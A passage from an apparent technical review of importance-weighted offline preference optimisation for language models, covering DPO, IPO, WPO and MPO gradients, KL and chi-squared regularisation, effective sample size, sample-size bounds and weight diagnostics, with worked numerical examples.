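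Nguyen and colleagues see such gaps as an advantage, because the weighted loss gives no update on responses that the generating policy could not have written. The probabilities of those responses can still change, however. In the dataset with only *a*, the derivative of the weighted average is +0.24, so a training step moves probability from *a* to *b*, the worse token, which never appears in the data.

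The developer must also know the probabilities $\mu(y \mid x)$, which must describe the sampler as it was run, including its temperature. *WPO* (2024), short for weighted preference optimisation, aims to simulate on-policy training without them by weighting each pair by the current policy's probabilities alone. Ackermann and colleagues show that leaving out the denominator, $\mu(y \mid x)$, is correct only if the generating policy was uniform. Suppose 80% of the stored tokens are *a* and 20% are *b*, while the current policy generates them 60% and 40% of the time. Weights of 0.6 and 0.4 give *a* 86% of the total influence, more than its 80% share in the unweighted data. The correct weights, $0.6/0.8 = 0.75$ and $0.4/0.2 = 2$, give it 60%.

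Finally, the label must depend only on the prompt and the two responses, so that its probability is the same whichever policy wrote them. This condition fails if the judge knows which model wrote each response and favours one model, or if a developer uses an old judge's labels to estimate the loss for a new judge. The derivation also assumes that the two responses are independent draws. Some datasets keep only the best and worst of several samples, so the probability of a stored pair depends on the judge and is not $\mu(y \mid x)\,\mu(y' \mid x)$.

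### Differentiated and detached weights

The parameters appear in both factors of the weighted loss, so its gradient has two terms:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{on}} = \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[W\,\nabla_\theta \ell(h_\theta)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[W\,\ell(h_\theta)\,\big(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) + \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big)\big].$$

The second term comes from differentiating $W$. It is the score-function term of the on-policy gradient, estimated from stored pairs. Tang and Munos call the first term the path-wise part. If the software treats $W$ as a constant, the loss becomes $\mathrm{sg}[W]\,\ell(h_\theta)$, which has the same value, but its gradient contains only the path-wise part.

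Online DPO, which applies the ordinary DPO update to freshly sampled and labelled pairs, follows the gradient with detached weights. *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses another language model as the judge and stops the gradient at both the sampling and the labelling steps. Stopping it at the sampling step removes the score-function term. Stopping it at the labelling step removes nothing more, because the label probability for two given responses does not depend on the parameters.

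A small calculation shows how much this omission can matter. Take the two-token policy with a uniform reference policy, $\beta = 1$ and a judge who always prefers *a*. Two identical tokens have a gap of 0 and a loss of 0.693. A mixed pair has a loss of $-\log 0.6 = 0.511$, and the policy draws one 48% of the time. The two parts of the gradient are:

| Part of the gradient at $\pi_\theta(a) = 0.6$ | Value |
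|---|---|
| Path-wise part (all that detached weights give) | −0.192 |
| Score-function part | +0.017 |
| Full gradient | −0.175 |

Both the detached and the full gradient raise the probability of *a* at this point. The score-function part is positive because raising the probability of *a* makes mixed pairs, which have the lower loss, rarer. The full gradient reaches zero when *a* has a probability of about 0.77. Beyond that, it lowers the probability of *a*, even though *a* is the better token, because the loss is lowest when the policy still samples *b* often enough to form mixed pairs. The detached gradient keeps raising the probability of *a*.

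Long responses are rarely identical, but pairs of similar quality still tend to have higher losses than pairs with a clear winner, so the full gradient can favour writing some bad responses. It is the correct gradient of the on-policy loss, but minimising that loss may not be a good goal. Guo and colleagues' results suggest that training can work well without the omitted term. In their summarisation task, human raters preferred online DPO's summary to ordinary DPO's in 64% of comparisons and ordinary DPO's in 8%, with ties in the rest. However, online DPO used labels from a large language model and ordinary DPO used labels from people, so sampling may not account for the whole difference.

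Detaching the weights also has a practical justification. *Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech?* (2026) explains that WPO does this so that the model cannot lower its loss by manipulating them. This would be less of a worry with exact importance weights and every response in the data, because the weights would average 1 and one could fall only if another rose. But a real dataset contains a tiny fraction of all possible responses, so all of its weights can fall together as probability moves to responses outside the dataset. Since DPO and IPO losses are never negative, the weighted loss then falls too.

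A developer who wants the full gradient can subtract a baseline $b$ and train on $W\,(\ell(h_\theta) - b)$. As with fresh samples, this leaves the expected gradient unchanged. In the 50/50 example, the gradients from single stored tokens are +0.48 for *a* and −1.44 for *b*. A baseline of 1.8 changes them to −0.38 and −0.58, so training on a stored *a* no longer makes *a* less likely.

### The regularisation argument

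Nguyen and colleagues want on-policy averages because they think ordinary DPO regularises the policy in the wrong place. Their argument builds on Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Preference Optimization*, who expand the loss around a gap of zero. For DPO, the expansion is

$$-\log\sigma(\beta h_\theta) \approx 0.693 - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\beta h_\theta + \tfrac{1}{8}\,\beta^2 h_\theta^2.$$

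The linear term makes the chosen response more likely relative to the rejected one. The quadratic term penalises large gaps, which keeps the policy near the reference policy. At $\beta h_\theta = 0.3$ the approximation matches the exact loss to three decimals (0.554), but at $\beta h_\theta = 3$ it gives 0.318, while the exact loss is 0.049. The IPO loss is already quadratic, so its expansion is exact.

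The question is whether this quadratic penalty does the same job as the KL penalty in RLHF. Write $L(y)$ for the log-ratio of a response and $s(y)$ for its score. The order of the two responses does not affect the square. For independent responses from the current policy,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta \tfrac{1}{2} h_\theta^2\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[(L(y)-L(y'))\,(s(y)-s(y'))\big] = 2\,\mathbb{E}[L(y)\,s(y)] = 2\,\nabla_\theta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

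The cross terms vanish because the responses are independent and the scores have mean zero. The expected gradient of the quadratic penalty therefore points in the same direction as the gradient of the KL penalty when the pairs are sampled from the current policy.

Published versions of this result give a different constant. Tang and colleagues omit the 2 because of a stray factor of ½ in their proof. Nguyen and colleagues first leave the constant unspecified, but the second half of their Theorem 1 sets it to 1. Two other results confirm the 2. Tang and Munos show that half the squared log-ratio of a single response has the KL gradient, and a pair contains two responses. In *VarGrad*, Richter, Boustati and colleagues (2020) prove that half the variance of the log-ratio also has the KL gradient. The average of $\tfrac{1}{2}h_\theta^2$ is the full variance, so its gradient is twice as large.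 In the two-token example with a uniform reference policy, the KL gradient is 0.097 and the pair gradient is 0.48 × 0.405 = 0.195. The missing 2 affects the strength of the penalty but not its direction.

The second half of Theorem 1 carries this over to stored pairs. If $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ wrote them, then, with the corrected constant,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[W\,\nabla_\theta \tfrac{1}{2} h_\theta^2\big] = 2\,\nabla_\theta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

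Here the weight is outside the gradient, so the result holds only for detached weights. Richter and colleagues give the same warning about their variance loss, which must be differentiated before the sampling distribution is set equal to the current policy. With differentiated weights, the penalty in the two-token example pulls the policy back towards the uniform reference when the probability of *a* is below about 0.92, but pushes it further away when the probability is higher. This happens because a policy that nearly always writes the same token produces few mixed pairs, and pairs of identical tokens have a gap of zero.

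For IPO with detached weights, the linear term also has a simple meaning, and the whole gradient is

$$-\frac{4}{\tau}\,\nabla_\theta\Big[\,P(\pi_\theta \succ \bar\pi) - \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})\Big],$$

where $P(\pi_\theta \succ \bar\pi)$ is the probability that a response from the current policy beats one from a frozen copy of it, $\bar\pi$. Each training step therefore raises the win rate against the current policy, minus a KL penalty of strength $\tau$. For DPO the same holds only approximately and for small gaps, because importance weights change where the loss is averaged but do not make the loss quadratic.

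### The same penalty on unweighted data

Without weights, and with responses from the reference policy, the scores no longer average zero and a cross term survives. Nguyen and colleagues derive

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[\nabla_\theta \tfrac{1}{2} h_\theta^2\big] = 2\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[L(y)\,s(y)] + 2\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta)\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[s(y)].$$

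Training moves against the gradient, so the extra term lowers the average log-probability of responses from the reference policy, both chosen and rejected. The term grows as the current policy moves away from the reference policy. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that training on stored data raises the probability of responses outside the data, which no judge has labelled.

The extra term pushes that way, but the other term can outweigh it. In the two-token example with $\pi_\theta(a) = 0.99$, the two terms are 3.88 and −1.58. Their sum of 2.30 still pulls the policy back, much harder than the on-policy penalty, whose gradient there is 0.09. Both tokens occur in that example's data, but the problem arises when some responses are missing from the data. If every stored response becomes less likely by the same factor, the gaps between them stay at zero and so does the penalty, even though the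 lost probability has gone to responses outside the data.

Tang and colleagues trained a summarisation model on fixed data and recorded the quadratic penalty and the KL divergence during training. Under strong regularisation the two rose together, the divergence from roughly 0.3 to 30 and the quadratic penalty from 0.03 to 3. Under weak regularisation, where the policy moved further, they tracked each other much less closely. This fits the idea that the quadratic penalty on stored data approximates the KL penalty only near the reference policy.

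Nguyen and colleagues tested the role of the weights on a problem with four possible responses:

| Response | Reference probability | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| $a_0$ | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| $a_1$ | 0.1 | 1 |
| $a_2$ | 0.1 | 0 |
| $a_3$ | 0.3 | 0 |

They computed the RLHF solution for these rewards and trained a policy to imitate it for values of $\beta$ between 0.05 and 1. They then measured the cosine similarity between the KL gradient and the gradient of the quadratic penalty, with and without importance weights. A similarity of 1 means the two gradients point the same way, and a negative similarity means they partly oppose each other. At high $\beta$, both versions agreed well with the KL gradient. As $\beta$ fell, the similarity dropped quickly and became negative without the weights, but stayed high with them.

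One can calculate the unweighted result directly for a policy with one logit per response. At the RLHF solution, the similarity is 0.91 for $\beta = 1$ and −0.05 for $\beta = 0.05$. At $\beta = 0.05$, $a_1$ has more than 99.9% of the probability, and $a_0$ is about 2,200 times less likely than under the reference policy. The KL penalty would raise the probability of $a_0$, but the unweighted penalty lowers it further. This is because $a_2$ and $a_3$ have fallen even more, so $a_0$ looks too likely compared with the average over the reference data.

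The weighted result is less informative. With detached weights and exact averages, the similarity must be 1 for any $\beta$, so the test mainly confirms the algebra. Exact averages are easy to compute with four responses, but for a language model they have to be estimated from a limited number of stored pairs. The test does not measure how noisy the weighted gradient then becomes.

### Weights for a choice between two given responses

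Jiang, Huang and Wei (2024), in *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling*, avoid large weights by changing what counts as an action. In their method, maximum preference optimisation (MPO), the prompt and both responses are given, and the action is to name one response as the better. The language model's probability of naming $y$ over $y'$ is

$$q_\theta(y) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y \mid x) + \pi_\theta(y' \mid x)} = \sigma\big(\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_\theta(y' \mid x)\big),$$

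and the reward is the judge's probability of making the same choice. Each stored pair reveals the reward for both actions, so Jiang and colleagues assign each a generating probability of ½. The importance weight is $q_\theta/0.5 = 2q_\theta$, which cannot exceed 2. For the earlier pair with log-probabilities of −40 and −39, the weights are 0.54 for naming the chosen response and 1.46 for naming the rejected one.

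Their Theorem 4.1 gives the gradient of the expected reward. The proof starts from the score-function estimator, inserts the weight and sums over the two actions. The ½ cancels, leaving the average of $\nabla_\theta q_\theta(y_w)$ over the stored pairs. MPO therefore maximises $q_\theta(y_w)$ directly. With only two actions, one can write out this sum without importance sampling, so the bounded weight is more a way to derive the loss than a correction for old data.

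The drawback is that MPO does not correct the distribution of responses. Its objective averages over pairs from the generating policy however far the current policy has moved, so a pair that the current policy would never generate counts as much as one that it generates often. Lowering both log-probabilities by 5 changes neither $q_\theta$ nor the DPO gap.

MPO also needs a separate regulariser, because $q_\theta$ contains no reference policy and an on-policy KL penalty would require fresh samples. Jiang and colleagues instead add the ordinary next-token training loss on the data that trained the reference policy. This avoids keeping a second model in memory. The added loss keeps the responses in that data likely, but it is not computed on responses from the current policy.

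Another weakness of MPO's gradient is the factor $q_\theta(y_w)\,q_\theta(y_l)$, which is close to zero whenever the policy strongly favours either response, including the wrong one. If the rejected response's log-probability is 10 higher than the preferred response's, the factor is about 0.00005. Jiang and colleagues therefore begin training with $q_\theta(y_l)$ alone as the factor, which amounts to minimising $-\log q_\theta(y_w)$, and switch to the original gradient later.

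In tests on a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, MPO without the regulariser matched DPO's average of 62.0% across a set of language benchmarks, compared with 59.1% for IPO and 58.3% before preference training. Another test trained the model first on mathematics and then on preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness. Accuracy on the school mathematics benchmark GSM8K fell from 64.8% to 58.9% with DPO but rose to 67.1% with MPO. MPO's regulariser kept training the model on the earlier data, which included mathematics, while DPO did not. The result is therefore evidence for reusing old training data, but only weak evidence about importance weights. Correcting the response distribution itself requires the ratio $\pi_\theta/\mu$, which is not capped at 2.

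## When the weights stay stable

Because the ratio $\pi_\theta/\mu$ has no such cap, the weighted loss can be wrong in almost every dataset even though it is correct on average. Suppose the current policy produces one response half the time, while the generating policy produces it once in a million. Its importance weight is 500,000, and a dataset of 10,000 responses has about a 1% chance of containing it. In the other 99% of datasets, the weighted average leaves out half of what the current policy produces. When the response appears once, it contributes a weight of 500,000/10,000 = 50 to the average instead of 0.5.

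### Token ratios multiply

The importance weight of a response is a product of token ratios:

$$w(y) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} r_t, \qquad r_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\mu(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}.$$

If each of 200 tokens is 5% more likely under the current policy, the weight is $1.05^{200} \approx 17{,}000$. If each is 5% less likely, the weight is $0.95^{200} \approx 0.00004$. Real responses contain tokens of both kinds, so much, but not all, of this effect cancels. The logarithm of the weight is a sum of 200 log-ratios, and if these are independent, its standard deviation grows with the square root of the response's length.

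Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization*, measured this growth while training a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to solve mathematics problems with a Python interpreter. At three points in training, the standard deviation of the running sum of log-ratios closely followed a square-root curve. Late in the responses, up to 20% of the running products fell outside the range 0.5 to 5, compared with almost none near the start. These responses came from a recent copy of the model, whereas a policy that trains on the same stored pairs throughout will probably drift further from the model that generated them.

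The next token's ratio averages exactly 1 under the generating policy, given the text so far. Each additional token therefore leaves the average weight at 1, but Zhang and colleagues prove that it makes the weights more variable unless the two policies assign the same probabilities to the possible next tokens.

### Effective sample size

The effective sample size (ESS) is the number of responses from the current policy that would give as precise an estimate as $N$ weighted responses from the generating policy. Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018), in *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size*, trace the usual approximation to a 1992 technical report by Kong:

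$$\mathrm{ESS} \approx \frac{N}{1+\mathrm{Var}_\mu(w)} = \frac{N}{\mathbb{E}_\mu[w^2]}.$$

The two forms are equal because the weights average 1. A simplified calculation explains the formula. Treat the weights as fixed numbers and the losses $f_i$ as independent with a common variance $\sigma^2$. The weighted average $\sum_i w_i f_i / \sum_i w_i$ then has variance $\sigma^2 / \widehat{\mathrm{ESS}}$, where

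$$\widehat{\mathrm{ESS}} = \frac{\big(\sum_i w_i\big)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

A developer can compute the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², from the stored data. Ten equal weights give 10, while one weight of 9 and nine weights of 1/9 give about 1.2. The formula is only a rule of thumb because, in real importance sampling, the weight and the loss both depend on the response.

The second moment $\mathbb{E}_\mu[w^2]$ also measures the distance between the two policies. The chi-squared divergence is the average squared deviation of the weight from 1, $\chi^2(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \mu) = \mathbb{E}_\mu[(w-1)^2]$, and

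$$\mathbb{E}_\mu[w^2] = \sum_y \frac{\pi_\theta(y)^2}{\mu(y)} = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}[w] = 1 + \chi^2(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \mu).$$

The effective fraction, ESS divided by $N$, is therefore $1/(1+\chi^2)$. In the two-token example, the weights of 1.2 and 0.8 have a second moment of 1.04, which gives an effective fraction of 0.96.

A preference loss uses the pair weight, which is the product of the two responses' weights. The responses are independent given the prompt, so the second moment of the pair weight is the square of the second moment for one response. The effective fraction is squared too, falling from 0.96 to 0.92 in the two-token example. This drop is small because 0.96 is close to 1, but squaring a small fraction shrinks it by a much larger factor.

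### The lognormal model

A simple model connects these fractions to drift at the level of tokens. Suppose the log-weight of a stored response has a normal distribution with variance $s^2$. Its mean must then be $-s^2/2$, since the weights have to average 1. The second moment of such a weight is $e^{s^2}$, so the effective fraction is $e^{-s^2}$ for one response and $e^{-2s^2}$ for a pair. If the $T$ token log-ratios are independent and each has standard deviation $\sigma$, then $s^2 = T\sigma^2$. For 200 tokens:

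| Spread of the log-ratio per token, $\sigma$ | $s^2$ | Effective fraction, one response | Effective fraction, pair | Effective pairs out of 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.61 | 0.37 | 37,000 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.14 | 0.02 | 1,800 |
| 0.2 | 8 | 0.0003 | 0.0000001 | 0.01 |

Raising the spread from 0.05 to 0.1 cuts the effective number of pairs to about a twentieth. Longer responses also reduce it, and 800 tokens at a spread of 0.05 give the same fractions as 200 tokens at 0.1. In the last row the effective number of pairs is below 1, so the weighted average of 100,000 stored pairs is less precise than the loss of one fresh pair.

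This result does not require a normal distribution. Zhang and colleagues show that the product of $T$ independent token ratios, each with chi-squared divergence $\delta$, has second moment $(1+\delta)^T$. With $\delta = 0.05^2 = 0.0025$ and 200 tokens, the effective fraction is again 0.61.

The assumption that the token ratios are independent matters more. Their deviations from 1 are uncorrelated, because each ratio averages 1 whatever came before it, but they are not independent if their size depends on the prompt or the preceding text. Suppose the spread is 0.05 for half the prompts and 0.15 for the other half. Using the average variance in the model gives an effective fraction of 0.08 for one response. The correct calculation averages the second moments, $e^{0.5}$ and $e^{4.5}$, and gives 0.02. A minority of prompts on which the policy has changed a lot can therefore account for most of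 the variance.

### A case with four responses

The four-response problem from the previous section allows an exact calculation. Let the generating policy also be the reference policy, and let the current policy be the RLHF solution:

| Response | Generating probability | Reward | Current probability (weight), $\beta = 0.5$ | Current probability (weight), $\beta = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a_0$ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.544 (1.09) | 0.033 (0.07) |
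| $a_1$ | 0.1 | 1 | 0.296 (2.96) | 0.967 (9.67) |
| $a_2$ | 0.1 | 0 | 0.040 (0.40) | 0.00004 (0.0004) |
| $a_3$ | 0.3 | 0 | 0.120 (0.40) | 0.0001 (0.0004) |

At $\beta = 0.5$ the second moment is 0.5 × 1.09² + 0.1 × 2.96² + 0.4 × 0.40² = 1.53. The effective fraction is 0.65 for one response and 0.43 for a pair. At $\beta = 0.1$ the second moment is 9.36, and the fractions fall to 0.11 and 0.01.

At $\beta = 0.1$, 94% of the pairs that the current policy writes consist of $a_1$ twice. Only 1% of stored pairs do, and each has a pair weight of 94. A dataset of 100 stored pairs has a 37% chance of containing none of them, in which case its average pair weight is about 0.07. It has another 37% chance of containing exactly one, which gives an average near 1. Otherwise it contains two or more, and the average is about 1.9 or higher. The weighted loss is unbiased across all of these datasets, but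 more than a third of them contain no pairs of the kind that makes up 94% of the current policy's output.

The effective fractions can't fall much further in this example. The generating policy produces $a_1$ a tenth of the time, so even if the current policy produced nothing else, the weight would be 10 and the effective fractions 0.10 and 0.01. They can fall far lower with a language model, because the current policy may often produce a response that had a probability of $10^{-20}$ under the generating policy.

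### How many samples a given divergence requires

Developers usually track the KL divergence rather than the chi-squared divergence. In *The sample size required in importance sampling*, Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015) proved that the required number of samples is roughly $e^L$, where $L = \mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \mu)$, under a condition on the spread of the log-weights. Responses from the current policy have an average log-weight of $L$, so a typical one is about $e^L$ times rarer under the generating policy. It therefore takes about $e^L$ stored responses to have a fair chance of including any given one of these typical responses.

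The theorem has two halves. With $n = e^{L+t}$ samples, where $t \ge 0$, the average absolute error of the weighted loss is at most

$$\|f\|\Big(e^{-t/4} + 2\sqrt{P\big(\log w(Y) > L + t/2\big)}\Big),$$

where $Y$ is a response from the current policy and $\|f\|$ is the root-mean-square loss under that policy. With only $n = e^{L-t}$ samples, the estimate fails even for a loss that always equals 1. Its weighted average is just the average weight, and the probability that this reaches $1-\delta$ is at most

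$$e^{-t/2} + \frac{P\big(\log w(Y) \le L - t/2\big)}{1-\delta}.$$

Both bounds are useful only if the log-weight of the current policy's responses stays close to its average. In the lognormal model, the log-weight has mean $s^2/2$ and standard deviation $s$ under the current policy, so $L = s^2/2$ and the threshold is sharp only to within a factor of about $e^{s}$ either way. The upper bound on the error also falls slowly above the threshold. Reducing its first term to 0.1 takes 10,000 times $e^L$ samples, although Chatterjee and Diaconis warn that this bound may not be tight.

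The KL requirement is never stricter than one based on the second moment. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) notes that $e^{L} \le 1 + \chi^2$ and that the gap can be arbitrarily large, because a few enormous weights can dominate a second moment, while the KL divergence depends only on their logarithms. In the lognormal model, $1+\chi^2$ is the square of $e^L$. Chatterjee and Diaconis use tosses of a fair coin to estimate averages for 100 tosses of a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. The KL threshold is about 3,700 samples, whereas the variance calculation gives 2.8 million. In *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size*, Sanz-Alonso (2016) derived necessary sample sizes from the KL and $\chi^2$ divergences and found that they gave sharper bounds than two symmetric distances, total variation and Hellinger.

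For language models, the required sample sizes soon become impossible to reach. In the summarisation experiments of Nguyen and colleagues, weighted DPO under weak regularisation settled at a root KL divergence of about 5.5, or a KL divergence of about 30 nats. The threshold is then $e^{30} \approx 10^{13}$ responses. A preference loss compares pairs, whose divergence is twice as large, so it needs about $e^{60} \approx 10^{26}$ pairs. Even if the true requirement were a billion times smaller, it would far exceed the size of any preference dataset.

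Some losses need more data than the overall divergence suggests. Suppose a developer wants to estimate the frequency of a rare type of response to within 10% of its true value. Chatterjee and Diaconis show that the exponent in the required sample size is then the divergence between $\mu$ and the current policy restricted to that type. If the two policies are identical and the type occurs once in 1,000 responses, the exponent is $\log 1{,}000$, which gives 1,000 samples. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (2026) restates these bounds and notes that they are more precise than the simple exponential threshold the result is known for.

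### Responses that the dataset does not contain

A softmax satisfies the formal support condition, but a finite dataset can still miss responses that have nonzero probability. A response with generating probability $p$ is missing from $N$ independent draws with probability $(1-p)^N$, or about $e^{-Np}$. In 100,000 draws, a response with $p = 10^{-4}$ is almost certain to appear, while one with $p = 10^{-6}$ has about a 90% chance of being missing.

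When responses are long, almost every possible response is so rare that it is unlikely to appear in the data. This is not a problem in itself, because an average over fresh samples also omits nearly all possible responses. The estimate goes wrong when a whole class of responses is common under the current policy but so rare under the generating policy that the data contains no examples of it.

Under the lognormal model, a divergence of 30 nats per response gives the log weights of stored pairs a mean of −60 and a standard deviation of 11. The largest of 100,000 such weights would be about $e^{-13}$, or 0.000002. The true average weight is 1, but it comes almost entirely from pairs that are not in the stored data. The weighted loss on the stored data and its gradient are therefore practically zero.

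This may explain part of what Nguyen and colleagues observed. They report that the average importance ratio fell during training, so that fewer and fewer pairs contributed to the updates. They compare the effect to early stopping and attribute it to the support of the reference policy. If some responses are impossible under that policy, they argue, the weighted loss is equivalent to the loss under a version of the current policy confined to the possible ones. The equivalence is not exact, because the weighted loss is $m^2$ times the confined policy's loss, where $m$ is the probability the current policy puts on the possible responses. With detached weights, this factor shrinks the gradient, so at $m = 0.1$ the update is a hundredth of its full size.

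A softmax gives every response a nonzero probability, so the support that matters here depends on the size of the dataset. A larger dataset from the same generating policy would contain rarer responses, and the updates would fade later. The stopping point therefore depends on the dataset size as well as the two policies, and there is no reason to expect it to coincide with the peak in true quality. Nguyen and colleagues also truncated the weights, so their runs do not test the estimator without truncation.

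### A bound with the largest weight

Ackermann and colleagues give a finite-sample guarantee for a related problem, fitting a reward model to reweighted preference pairs. Assume that the loss of a pair never exceeds $C$ and that the pair weight never exceeds $W$. Their Theorem 1 states that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the on-policy loss of the fitted model exceeds that of the best model in its class by at most

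$$4W\,\mathfrak{R}_N(\mathcal{F}) + W C \sqrt{\frac{2}{N}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}}.$$

The Rademacher complexity $\mathfrak{R}_N(\mathcal{F})$ measures how well the class of models can fit random labels on $N$ pairs, and it shrinks as $N$ grows. Both terms of the bound are proportional to $W$. With 100,000 pairs and $\delta = 0.05$, the second term is $0.0086\,WC$. For $W = 1$, this is under 1% of the maximum loss. For the four-response problem at $\beta = 0.1$, where the largest pair weight is 94, it is 80% of the maximum loss, so the bound rules out very little. Because the second term is proportional to $1/\sqrt{N}$, making it as small for $W = 94$ as for $W = 1$ takes 94² ≈ 8,800 times as many pairs.

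Because the weights average 1, their second moment is at most the maximum weight $W$, so the effective sample size is at least $1/W$ of the actual sample size. In the four-response problem, it is close to this bound because one kind of pair dominates. For a language model, $W$ may come from a response that almost never occurs, in which case the bound is much too low.

Two assumptions limit what the theorem implies for weighted DPO. The theorem assumes that the loss has an upper limit, but the DPO loss has none unless the developer restricts the gap $h_\theta$. It also assumes that the policy whose probabilities supply the weights stays fixed while the reward model is fitted. In weighted DPO, the same network determines both the loss and the weights, so training can change the weights in a way that the proof does not cover.

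### Chi-squared regularisation

If the second moment of the weights is the problem, training can penalise it. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, arrive at this penalty from a different direction. They ask how well data from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ cover a policy $\pi$, and measure it by the coverage coefficient

$$\mathcal{C}^{\pi} = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right].$$

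When the reference policy wrote the data, this is exactly the second moment of the importance weights. (They define the chi-squared divergence with an extra factor of ½, so in their notation the coefficient is 1 plus twice the divergence.)

$\chi$PO trains without importance weights. It is DPO with the log-ratio of each response, $\log w$, replaced by $w + \log w$. The extra $w$ corresponds to a chi-squared penalty added to the KL penalty in the RLHF problem. For rewards between 0 and $R$, the KL penalty alone allows the optimal policy to have weights as large as about $e^{R/\beta}$. With both penalties, the limit is about $1 + R/\beta$, up to a constant factor. At $R = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, these limits are about 22,000 and 11.

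Huang and colleagues prove that $\chi$PO comes within $\varepsilon$ of the average reward of any comparison policy with a number of pairs proportional to that policy's coverage coefficient divided by $\varepsilon^2$. Since $n/\mathcal{C}^{\pi}$ is the effective sample size for that policy, the effective sample size required is proportional to $1/\varepsilon^2$. The guarantee assumes Bradley-Terry preferences, bounded rewards and a network able to represent the optimal policy, and its constant grows exponentially with $R$. Poor coverage of other policies does not weaken the guarantee, because the coefficient measures coverage of the comparison policy alone. For ordinary DPO, the number of pairs needed depends on the worst-covered policy that the network can represent.

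In the four-response problem at $\beta = 0.1$, adding the chi-squared penalty lowers the weight of $a_1$ from 9.67 to 4.60. The effective fraction rises from 0.11 to 0.37 for one response and from 0.01 to 0.14 for a pair, but the average reward falls from 0.98 to 0.73. Most of the gain comes from staying closer to the reference policy, since a KL penalty alone with $\beta = 0.28$ gives the same average reward and an effective fraction of 0.33. The chi-squared penalty helps more when the reference policy gives some high-reward responses a tiny probability, because $e^{R/\beta}$ and $1 + R/\beta$ then differ substantially.

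### Diagnostics

Nobody can compute the true second moment for a language model, so a developer has to rely on the stored weights or sample new responses. All the checks below also work with pair weights.

The average weight is the simplest check, because it should equal 1. A value far from 1 means the dataset is too small for the drift or the denominator is wrong. The developer should compute the average on held-out responses, since training can push down the weights of the pairs it uses.

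The effective sample size $\widehat{\mathrm{ESS}}$ measures how unevenly the stored weights are distributed. It lies between 1 and $N$, so it can't show when an estimate is less accurate than one from a single fresh sample. Elvira and colleagues compared it with the true effective sample size for a normal target distribution and samples from a shifted copy. The formula overestimated the true value in every case, and by more as the shift grew. When they changed the width of the sampling distribution instead, the formula sometimes underestimated it. The formula also doesn't take the loss into account, so it equals $N$ when all weights are 1, even if the average loss depends on a rare response. Elvira and colleagues propose multiplying each weight by the size of its loss before applying the formula, which shows whether a few stored pairs dominate the weighted loss.

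Chatterjee and Diaconis recommend using the largest weight's share of the total, averaged over repeated samples, as a diagnostic, with 0.01 as a possible threshold. They advise against using the estimated variance of the weighted average, which stayed small in the coin example throughout a run of up to a million samples, although the actual error did not. They also prove that, for any tolerance, there is one sample size at which the estimated variance will probably fall within that tolerance, however hard the problem. The sample size in their proof is astronomically large, so the theorem matters mainly in principle.

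In *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling*, Vehtari, Gelman and Gabry (2015) fit a generalised Pareto distribution, a standard model for extreme values, to the largest weights, about 950 in a sample of 100,000. Its shape parameter $k$ describes how heavy the upper tail is. The variance of the weights is finite when $k$ is below 0.5, and their software warns that the estimate is unreliable when $k$ is above 0.7. A language model with a maximum response length has finitely many possible responses, so the variance cannot be infinite, but a high $k$ still means that larger samples will keep producing much larger weights.

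All of these numbers come from stored responses. Chatterjee and Diaconis describe a case that defeats their own test. The generating policy chooses evenly among, say, a million responses. The current policy writes one of them half the time and spreads the other half evenly over the rest. The favoured response has a weight of about 500,000 and every other response has a weight of 0.5. A dataset of 1,000 responses lacks the favoured one 99.9% of the time, and the diagnostics then read as follows:

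| Diagnostic | Reading | Warning? |
|---|---|---|
| Average weight | 0.5 | Yes, it should be 1 |
| Effective sample size | 1,000 out of 1,000 | No |
| Largest weight's share | 0.001 | No |
| Estimated variance of the average weight | 0 | No |
| Pareto $k$ | All weights are equal, so there is no tail to fit | No |

The true effective sample size is 0.004. Only the average weight indicates a problem, and it would not if the missing responses made up 1% of the current policy's output instead of half. Even at 1%, those responses could matter if their losses were high.

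Language models allow a further check that many applications of importance sampling do not. The developer can sample a few hundred responses from the current policy and compute their probabilities under the generating policy, without any labels. The average log-ratio of these responses estimates the KL divergence. In the example with a million responses, well over a million stored responses are needed, even though the average log-ratio of 6.2 suggests that about 500 would be enough. The average is misleading there because half of the log-ratios are −0.7 and half are 13.1. The developer should therefore look at the whole distribution of log-ratios. Any response whose log-ratio is well above the logarithm of the dataset's size, 6.9 here, belongs to a part of the current policy's output that the stored data barely represent. The check can still miss rare types of response, since 200 fresh samples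 have about an 82% chance of missing a type that occurs once in 1,000.

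## What truncated, flattened and token-level weights estimate

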